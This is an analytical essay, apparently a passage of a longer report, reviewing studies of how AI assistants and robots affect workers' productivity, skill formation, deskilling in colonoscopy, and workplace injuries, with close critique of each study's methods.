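Customer service software logs the length of every conversation, including those from before the AI tool was introduced, so researchers can easily measure output. They would have to survey workers with and without the tool, both before and after its introduction, to learn whether the work has become more tiring. The firms that give researchers access usually care most about whether the tool pays for itself.

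Researchers tend to measure productivity first and study workers' experience later or separately. A talk notice from LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, describes a research project with two field studies of AI in a call centre, the first on productivity and the second on job satisfaction, trust and skills. *Humans in the Loop*, an MIT paper from April 2026, still called AI's effect on the quality of American workers' jobs largely unclear.

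A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, is not reliable evidence either way about how AI affects productivity or job satisfaction. MIT disowned it in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper reported that an AI tool made materials scientists more productive and less satisfied with their work, and many writers cited it as evidence that AI makes good jobs worse.

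### A chat assistant for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), the best-known workplace study of generative AI, examined a staggered rollout using data on 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat from small American businesses. A typical chat took 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

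The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The assistant's developer trained the model further on past chats, labelled by results such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a conversation, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and the agent could edit or ignore them. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average.

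Each new user needed a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions, so agents on the same team got the assistant at different times. In October 2020 about 5% of the agents on an average team had it, and by January 2021 about 70% did.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the assistant helped agents resolve 0.3 more chats an hour, a gain of 15%. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 an hour, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, but most of that difference has other causes. The agents who got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, and agents generally get faster with experience. The 15% estimate allows for both.

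The effect varied widely with agents' skill. Agents in the bottom fifth for skill resolved 36% more chats an hour. Those in the top fifth had no significant gain, and they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower customer ratings. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The tool probably passed on the habits of the best agents, who therefore had little to learn from it. Consistent with this, the wording of weaker agents' messages moved closer to that of stronger agents' messages after the rollout.

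The firm introduced the assistant about two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the 15% gain is a poor guide to what a current model would add. The pattern of gains may not last either, because a model that outperforms the best agents could help them too, or do the work without them.

Unusually, the study also recorded how customers treated the agents. Customers in these chats swear, insult agents and type in capitals. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of each customer's messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the average rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation, with the assistant. Requests to speak to a manager, previously made in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Less abuse makes the job better, since abuse causes much of its stress.

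The customers' greater politeness is only indirect evidence of how the agents felt. The tone of the agents' own messages hardly changed, but staying polite is part of their job, so their tone doesn't show how they felt either. They also handled about 15% more chats an hour, partly by having more chats open at once. Nobody asked whether the politer customers made up for the faster pace.

Staff turnover is the closest measure of what the agents themselves thought of the assistant. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, from a base of 25%. This evidence is weaker than the productivity result because a person leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same agent before and after. Managers may also have favoured people they expected to stay when choosing who got the assistant.

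When the assistant failed for a few minutes or hours, agents' chats were still 15–25% shorter than before they had ever used it, a sign that they had not only been copying its suggestions. The time saved was small when the outage came a month after they got the assistant, and larger after three months. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start saved time during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. This fits the idea that agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted.

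Taken literally, these figures mean that agents were faster without the assistant, since chats were only 10–15% shorter when it was working. More probably, the outages were too rare for a precise estimate or coincided with easier chats. The outage data also cover only the length of chats, not whether the agent solved the problem. Experiments that deliberately remove a tool are a better test of skill.

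### The trial at Alibaba

The software company randomised only a pilot of about 50 agents, while Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, randomised 5,940, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the four-week trial in January and February 2024. Alibaba's agents dealt with refunds, exchanges and shipping fees after a chatbot had failed to settle the matter, usually with two or three chats open at a time. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

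Agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of agents never used one. The researchers therefore report both the effect of having access to the assistant and an estimate of the effect of using it in every chat. Access raised an agent's daily rate of use by about 25 percentage points, so the second figure is roughly four times the first. This scaling assumes that the assistant doesn't affect agents who ignore it. Results for the agents who never used it didn't change significantly, which supports the assumption.

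| Measure | Effect of having the assistant | Estimated effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No change | No change |

Customers were a little happier, but 38% of chats still led to another contact about the same problem. Ni and colleagues point to Alibaba's rules on what an agent may offer, which did not change during the study. The assistant sped up the work, so an agent could diagnose a disputed refund sooner, but it gave the agent no more authority to grant one.

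As at the software company, the weakest agents gained most. Among agents in the bottom fifth by earlier ratings, access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back. The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted how the best agents worked. Those who used it spent longer in other chats and took longer to reply late in a conversation.

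These gaps between strong and weak agents are probably overstated. The researchers sorted agents by their ratings in the same four weeks that serve as the "before" period, so some of the bottom fifth had just had a bad month and would have improved anyway, while some of the top fifth would have slipped. Comparing treated agents with untreated agents in the same fifth would remove the problem, but the published method lists no separate adjustment over time for each fifth. The estimated gain of 0.81 is also almost identical to the unadjusted rise in the treated group's ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. A like-for-like comparison would produce that estimate only if untreated agents in the bottom fifth had hardly improved. This problem does not affect the averages for the whole trial. It also matters less for the software company's result, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same pattern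 and found that weak, middling and strong agents had all improved.

Alibaba surveyed the agents anonymously five months later and received 834 responses. About two-thirds of both the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked agents agreed that the suggestions made their work easier. Two-thirds of all respondents said they tended to follow suggestions at peak hours, which suggests that many used the assistant to cope with a heavy load. Every agent had access to the assistant by then, so the survey had no comparison group, and it missed agents who had quit.

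### Feedback through a trainer

An AI tool can change the jobs of workers who do not use it themselves. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied a European financial company whose 147 call-centre agents mostly had a one-to-one training session every two weeks. Trainers used to prepare by picking three of the agent's recent calls, but both trainers and agents complained that these were unrepresentative. In 2023 the company began using software that classified every call by topic, time on hold and habits of speech. Trainers saw the results and decided what to pass on to agents. Two of the five teams started in May, two in July and one in November.

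Calls had averaged 636 seconds and became about a minute, or 10%, shorter. The reduction was 131 seconds for agents with less than four months' experience and 41 seconds for the others. The newer agents put callers on hold for less time and improved most on the topics they had found hard. The more experienced agents used fewer filler words and hedges such as "maybe".

This is better evidence of learning than the outages, because the agents had no AI help during any call. They had either learned something or felt pressure to hurry, since the company wanted calls to take less than 600 seconds. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, which suggests they weren't just hurrying, but the increase was only marginally significant and customers rated just 7% of calls. A larger worry is that the company introduced the software team by team and there were only five teams, so anything else that happened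 to one of them could be mistaken for an effect of the training.

The study did not measure how the agents felt, but other researchers on the same project interviewed 14 agents and four trainers. According to IAB-Forum, the online magazine of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, most agents found the new feedback more precise and constructive, and some liked seeing proof of their progress. Two felt more closely monitored by the AI. The software produced the kind of record that Zuboff described, and the trainers used it to teach, but the agents never had direct access to it.

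### Email, meetings and evenings

Office work is harder to study than customer support, where everyone does the same measurable job. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Randomly selected workers got a generative AI tool built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing.

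In the second half of the trial, 80% of the people offered the tool used it, and those users spent two hours less on email each week. If the tool made no difference to the rest, the average saving across everyone offered it was about 1.6 hours a week. Users also worked less outside regular hours, which matters for job quality because evening work leaves people less time to recover.

A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), identifies the tool as Microsoft's Copilot and finds that people with it answered as many email conversations as colleagues without it, but somewhat faster. They did not spend less time in meetings, even though they used Copilot most for summarising them. According to the report, better summaries make meetings more useful, so people may hold more of them.

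Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks that people did. This doesn't show that AI leaves office jobs unchanged, because the trial gave the tool to individuals. Someone whose colleagues work as before can clear an inbox faster but can't easily drop a weekly meeting or reassign part of the job. To test whether jobs change in that way, a trial would have to give the tool to whole teams and let them reorganise.

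None of these four studies measured pay or security. Turnover at the software company comes closest to security, but it doesn't separate people who quit from people who lost their jobs. The studies cover control, safety and learning unevenly.

| Study | Control | Safety | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Only how often agents followed suggestions | Customers' tone, but not agents' stress | Speed during outages |
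| Ni and colleagues | Only how often agents used suggestions | Time spent switching between chats, but not strain | Not measured |
| Fouarge and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Performance after training, especially on hard topics |
| Dillon and colleagues | When people worked, but not their say over it | Work outside regular hours, but not strain | Not measured |

### Who gains when a novice performs like an expert

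A new support agent who performs as well in her second month as others do in their seventh has an easier start, with fewer angry customers and fewer requests to speak to a manager. Whether she earns more is uncertain. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of an agent's take-home pay, and they thought the assistant might have increased those bonuses. But they warned that firms commonly raise targets when too many people hit them.

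Raising a performance target after introducing an AI assistant can hurt experts more than novices. Suppose a support centre pays a bonus to agents who resolve at least 2.4 chats an hour. The assistant raises a novice's rate from 1.8 to 2.5, while an expert's stays at 2.8, so both earn the bonus. If managers then raise the target to 2.9, both lose it. The novice's pay returns to what it was before the assistant arrived, but the expert now earns less than she did then, although her work is as good as ever.

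The novice's gain may also shrink over time. If Autor and Thompson are right that pay falls when a job needs less expertise, she would reach full speed sooner but earn less for it.

The firm gains more clearly, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that it could handle the same number of problems in 12% fewer hours of work. It may also save on recruitment. By industry estimates, 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, and replacing one in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000. If better service brings in more questions, the firm might still need all its agents, and only employment records can show whether it keeps them.

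The experts are in the weakest position. They got no faster, and the skill that set them apart became less scarce. Much of the assistant's advice was learned from their conversations, but in the 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that firms generally do not pay top workers for this contribution.

The arrangement may eventually harm the firm too. The best agents followed more of the suggestions over time, even though this seems to have made their work slightly worse. If they stop finding their own solutions, there will be fewer good examples for training later versions of the assistant. There was no sign of this during the study, since agents who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who had started earlier. One manager said that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the assistant's suggestions and write better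 ones. Improving the assistant then becomes a task these agents can ask the firm to pay for, rather than an unpaid by-product of their work.

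## Experiments on learning and skill loss

A support agent who performs as well in her second month as others do in their seventh may have learned what they know, or she may be relying on the AI assistant. Most workplace trials don't show which, because they measure people's performance while the tool is running. The unplanned outages at the software company briefly showed how agents worked without it. Other researchers deliberately remove the tool and test what people can do on their own.

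Debates about AI and skill often merge three questions: whether people perform better with AI, whether they learn less while using it, and whether they lose skills they already had. The answers can differ, because AI can improve someone's report without teaching them anything about writing reports, and a trainee can fail to learn a new skill without losing any old ones. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but contain only what people produce with AI, not what they can do afterwards.

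| Question | Whom to study | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Do people perform better with AI? | Anyone who does the task | Work done with the tool and work done without it |
| Do people learn less while using AI? | People new to the skill | Unaided test scores after practice with the tool and after practice without it |
| Do people lose a skill they already had? | People who have mastered the skill | Unaided work before and after a long period of use, and the same for similar people who never got the tool |

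Writers use "deskilling" for both a failure to learn and a loss of the worker's existing skill.

### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code), which they often have to do at work. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used the library, Trio, which helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

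Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

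The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors was a large part of how the group without AI learned.

The researchers told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150, so nobody had much reason to learn the Trio library for its own sake. An engineer who will need the library again next month might use the assistant differently. The researchers also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

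*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger online trials with 1,222 participants in total. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some of these participants had an assistant that already had the solutions and would give one if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

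| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from the assistant. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In the second trial, they screened people before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

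People who skipped problems also hadn't necessarily learned less. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and some participants may have been unwilling to do by hand what a machine had just been doing. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people think a problem should take. That would be an effect of AI, but it might wear off by the next morning, and they tested people only immediately afterwards. Losses can last longer. In Barcaui's trial of 120 students, which Fan summarises, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

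### When AI access helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70% of those did. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they came back for a longer test and another essay, also without AI.

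Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 61st percentile. A week later it was 0.21 standard deviations, and graders also gave higher ratings to the essays these students wrote without AI. The students with AI had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

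Rule-breaking weakens the evidence for the immediate gain. Students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so its result avoids this problem, but it is less certain statistically (*p* = 0.068). It still shouldn't be read as no effect, because the essay results are in the same direction.

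### Explanations or finished answers

How people used the tools may explain much of the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61% of AI users worked with the tool, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% mainly had it do the work for them. The students who handed the writing over to AI submitted better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, 61% of participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI.

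Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants who used AI and grouped them by how they used it. Half asked conceptual questions or asked for explanations of the code, and they averaged about 69% on the quiz. The other half relied on the assistant to write or repair the code and averaged about 33%. People who asked only conceptual questions finished in 22 minutes on average, not much longer than the 19.5 minutes taken by those who delegated everything.

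This contrast is weaker evidence than the main results because access to AI was assigned at random, but participants chose how to use it. People who ask for explanations may be more able or more interested to begin with. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, 37 people had the assistant but reported not using it, so they practised under much the same conditions as the group without AI. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than that group. The most likely reason is that they were better at fractions or more determined, although a short, easy test beforehand had shown no significant difference.

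The programmers who asked for explanations may also have been stronger to begin with. If so, their 69% average should be compared with the scores of the stronger half of the group without AI. That group averaged 67% overall, so its stronger half presumably scored well above that. Asking for explanations may therefore have reduced the loss without removing it.

Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that randomised what an AI assistant offered to about a thousand high-school students. A standard chatbot raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, and exam scores were not detectably different from those of students without AI. Randomisation makes this better evidence that finished answers harm learning, but the trial does not show that hints teach more than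 ordinary practice.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied how many points people had to spend to get help. The 124 participants put six objects in order by following logical clues. They worked alone first, then in a phase when some could spend points to learn where an object belonged, then alone again. People asked for help about twice as often when it took fewer points. Everyone got faster with practice, but the group that needed fewer points for help improved least, by 1.32 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.95 for people who had no help available. With about 40 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance.

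Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle phase to predict how they would do alone in the last one. The prediction was too high for people who had used help and too low for those who hadn't. A manager who judges a trainee by work done with an assistant could similarly overestimate what the trainee can do alone. The number of requests for help mattered little once the researchers accounted for how long people worked on a puzzle before asking. People who tried for longer improved more, but this too was their own choice, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

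The experiments also gave people different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded correct test answers with lottery tickets, while Shen and Tamkin asked participants to work quickly. The skills differed as well. People can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but learning to find errors in code takes practice. Many jobs are closer to the programming experiment in both respects. If a firm sets tight targets, it makes sense for workers to ask the AI for the finished answer, and the pace of work may then determine how much they learn.

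### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

These experiments test people who are learning or practising something. The best-known study of skill loss in an established profession is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before the software was introduced with those done without it afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

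Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, which is about 21% of the earlier rate. Bloomberg Law's *AI Eroded Doctors’ Ability to Spot Cancer Within Months in Study* (2025) used the relative figure, "about 20%". The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

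Something other than AI may have caused at least part of the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of similar length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

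The study also had no comparison group of centres that never got the software, so any general change over those months would look like an effect of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation as one possible change. Budzyń and colleagues point out that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as they would if those centres had just had an unusually good few months. That could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it explains less convincingly why they fell at all four.

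The results with AI are harder to explain by a simple loss of skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, still below their rate of 28.4% before they had the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without it.

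If the doctors did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because they were still doing nearly as many unaided examinations as before. A change in attention or motivation, which Budzyń and colleagues propose, fits better and would be easier to reverse than forgetting how to recognise an adenoma.

A Norwegian trial fits that interpretation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had similar software, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

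| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group differed significantly from its baseline once the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may be temporary, since they were still switching between days with and without AI.

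The Norwegian result doesn't fully refute the Polish one. The study left out the smallest polyps, so it could miss a decline limited to those. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, and by then the group had gained more than a year's experience on average, which could hide a loss. Added experience could also hide a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI held up. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result "a reassuring signal". Together, the colonoscopy studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested, but they don't rule out a lapse in attention while the tool is in regular use.

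### Preventing the loss

Mori says in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that there is "no established solution" to the loss of workers' skills. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators work manually for a short period in each shift. Doctors at the Polish centres also worked without the software on some days, though not as deliberate practice, and detection still fell. Manual practice may not be enough if the problem is attention.

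If an assistant gives only hints, a worker with a deadline can open a different chatbot. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, therefore left full answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. In their online experiment, 704 people practised fractions with an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete solution on request. Between problems, some saw a message about how much help they had asked for so far and what that meant for their skill. Some earned points for working independently: 10 for a correct answer with no more than general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution.

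The points had no detectable effect, but the feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a complete answer by 0.47 and the odds of success on the later unaided test by 1.51. With feedback, someone who would otherwise ask for the answer to half the problems would ask for the answer to about a third, and someone who would otherwise get 70% on the test would get about 78%.

This is one of the few results to show that people can keep full access to AI and still learn more, and the feedback would be easy to add to a workplace tool. But the participants were practising school arithmetic in a single session, with nobody waiting for the results. At work, a message about learning would have to compete with the demands of waiting customers. Despite its title, the study tested learning, and it doesn't show that feedback would keep an experienced worker's skill from fading.

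### From one session to years on the job

Liu and colleagues' experiment took each participant about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour, but skill at a job takes months or years to build. A small loss in each session could add up, or people could notice that they were learning little and change how they used the tool. The agents at the software company seemed to learn more from their assistant over time, which suggests that using an assistant can also build skill.

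Studies that cover longer periods do not use random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Fan, 2026) used records from a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It found that students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve, and that they did worse on later supervised tests while their unsupervised scores rose. That difference makes AI a likely cause, but these were students, not employees. The closest workplace case is a 2018 study, described in Scientific American, of accountants who had used an older automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Modern AI assistants have not been around long enough for researchers to repeat that study, although one case study has followed cancer specialists for a year.

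The accountants' loss of skill mattered because they could no longer use the system. If a tool stays available, forgetting how to work without it may not harm the worker. Most people who can no longer navigate without a phone don't miss the skill. Even where a skill used to earn money, as taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets did, practising it will not restore the advantage once everyone has the tool.

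The situation is different when the worker has to check what the tool produces. The programmers who used AI did worst at finding errors, the skill they would need to supervise AI-written code. An engineer who has to answer for code she can't check has responsibility without much control, which is bad for both her and the firm. Better AI leaves her fewer errors to catch, but, as Bainbridge argued about automated plants, it also makes the remaining ones harder to handle.

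Losing a skill can also weaken a worker's position in the labour market. Someone who can do the job only with one employer's system has fewer other jobs to choose from, and in the model by Fahn and colleagues, workers with worse alternatives end up with worse jobs. This matters less if employers all use similar tools. Skill loss matters most for people starting their careers, who may need basic skills to learn advanced ones and may also find fewer entry-level jobs in which to practise the basics.

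Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Scientific American, hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over. Employees can't always make that choice alone, because practice takes time that the employer pays for. The employer pays straight away, but if the worker later changes jobs, the new firm gets the benefit.

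## Injury records and robots

A four-week workplace trial can show whether people work faster, but it is too short to show whether fewer get hurt. In hazardous American industries, about seven in every 100 workers have a recorded injury each year, so such a trial would record roughly one injury for every 200 workers. Safety researchers therefore use the injury records that governments require employers to keep, which cover thousands of workplaces over several years.

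American employers must record an injury if it needs more than first aid, keeps the worker at home or stops her from doing her normal tasks. Many of them must send their figures to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The injury rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A warehouse with 30 injuries and a million hours of work has a rate of 6.

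These records contain nothing about robots, so researchers get that information elsewhere. At a single company, they may be able to find out which sites use robots and directly compare injury rates at sites with and without them. For a whole country, they usually know only how many robots each industry has, so they estimate the number in each area from the industries its people work in.

### Gaps in the records

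An injury enters the records only if the worker reports it and the employer agrees that it counts. A US Senate committee that investigated Amazon for 18 months concluded in December 2024 that the company under-recorded injuries, partly by not referring workers to outside doctors. An injury treated only with first aid may never count. The committee also found a stark difference between Amazon's internal and published injury rates, according to *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions.

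Workers' accounts also suggest that the official injury rate leaves out a lot of pain. In a university survey described by Fortune (2023), 69% of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion. However, that figure includes exhaustion, which is not an injury, and workers in pain may have been more likely to respond.

Under-reporting distorts a comparison between workplaces with and without robots only if one group leaves more injuries out of its records than the other. Deaths are much harder to leave out, so studies that count them are a useful check.

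An injury rate can also fall because the mix of workers changes, which is called a composition effect. Suppose a factory has 10 welders, who suffer 20 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 90 other employees, who suffer 5 per 100. The factory's overall rate is 6.5. If robots replace all the welders, the rate falls to 5, although the other 90 people are no safer.

Severity is hard to measure too. Researchers often call an injury severe if the worker missed at least a day of work, but whether a worker misses a day depends partly on the employer. A packer who strains her back counts as severely injured if she stays at home, but not if the firm gives her a few weeks of light duty checking labels. A firm that creates more light-duty jobs will therefore report fewer severe injuries even if the same number of people get hurt.

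### Robots in American factories

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) links robots to OSHA injury records from 2005 to 2011, which cover about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in hazardous industries. The researchers did not know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated exposure for each commuting zone, an area within which people live and work. They multiplied each industry's share of the area's jobs in 1990 by the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally, then added up the results.

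For example, suppose 10% of an area's jobs in 1990 were in car-making and 5% were in electronics. If American car-makers have 40 robots per thousand workers and electronics firms have 10, the area's exposure is 0.10 × 40 + 0.05 × 10, or 4.5 robots per thousand workers. If car-makers then increase from 40 to 60 robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure rises by 2, while exposure in an area with no car plants stays the same.

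American firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect injuries. A fast-growing firm, for example, might install robots and also hire many inexperienced people, who get hurt more often. Gihleb and colleagues therefore used robot adoption in nine European countries as an instrument, a variable that predicts American robot use but should have no other connection with American injuries. If car-makers in France and Germany are also buying more robots, the likely reason is that robots have improved. The researchers predicted each American area's exposure to robots from the European figures and the area's mix of jobs in 1970, and used only the predicted exposure to estimate the effect on injuries.

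| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Average | Effect of one standard deviation more robots |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.1 | −1.2 (16% fewer) |
| Injuries leading to days off, restricted work or a transfer | 4.2 | −0.8 (20% fewer) |
| Injuries leading to days off | 2.2 | No significant change |

One standard deviation in robot exposure is 1.34 robots per thousand workers, much more than the actual rise of about 0.37 between 2005 and 2011. That rise was enough to prevent about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers. The fall in injuries came from manufacturing, where an increase of one standard deviation meant 1.75 fewer injuries per 100 workers. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect in shops, transport or services, which had few industrial robots.

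The instrument would be invalid if something else, such as competition from China, affected the same industries on both continents. The result holds when the researchers allow for Chinese imports. They also found that the areas that later gained the most robots had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001.

The main weakness is that exposure is measured by area, so a factory with no robots gets the same score as the car plant next door. The researchers stress that they measured injuries per worker, so job losses alone can't explain the fall. This doesn't rule out the composition effect in the welding example. They found that more exposed areas had 6.3% fewer people in the most physically demanding occupations, but that would happen whether robots made jobs lighter or eliminated the heaviest ones.

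Injuries leading to days off did not fall, which is also odd. Most of the decline was in cases where the worker came in but could not do her usual job, and the rest was in milder cases. Robots may have prevented mainly the less serious injuries, or employers may have recorded days off less reliably, a problem Gihleb and colleagues mention.

### The same people over time in Germany

Surveys that follow individuals are less prone to the composition effect. Gihleb and colleagues used a German survey that tracked 6,228 people between 1994 and 2016. They measured each person's exposure to robots by the industry where that person worked in 1994, even if he or she later left it, and looked at how health changed as that industry added robots.

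A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced the share of people with a doctor-assessed disability by 0.3 percentage points, about 5% of the average. It reduced the share working in highly physical occupations by 0.8 points, or 4%, though this result was only marginally significant. Both effects were larger when the researchers estimated exposure from the trade people had trained for at school. There was no sign of harm to mental health, and no fall in satisfaction with work or life.

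These results describe changes for workers more than changes in the jobs themselves. If a robot takes over a welder's work and he moves to an office job, the survey records him as having a less physical occupation, even though welding is no easier. The move is still an improvement for him, provided the office job pays as much.

### Health in areas exposed to robots

In the United States, the areas with fewer injuries also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in robots raised these deaths by 10.5%. People surveyed in the more exposed areas reported about half a day more of poor mental health a month, a 15% increase. The suicide rate did not change significantly.

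These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who had lost their jobs and people who had never worked near a robot. The researchers suggest that economic insecurity is the cause, since earlier work found that robots reduced employment and income in exposed American areas. In Germany, factories retrained many workers, and new service jobs made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. That fits the lack of harm to mental health there, and it suggests that losing a job, or fearing its loss, does more damage than working beside a robot.

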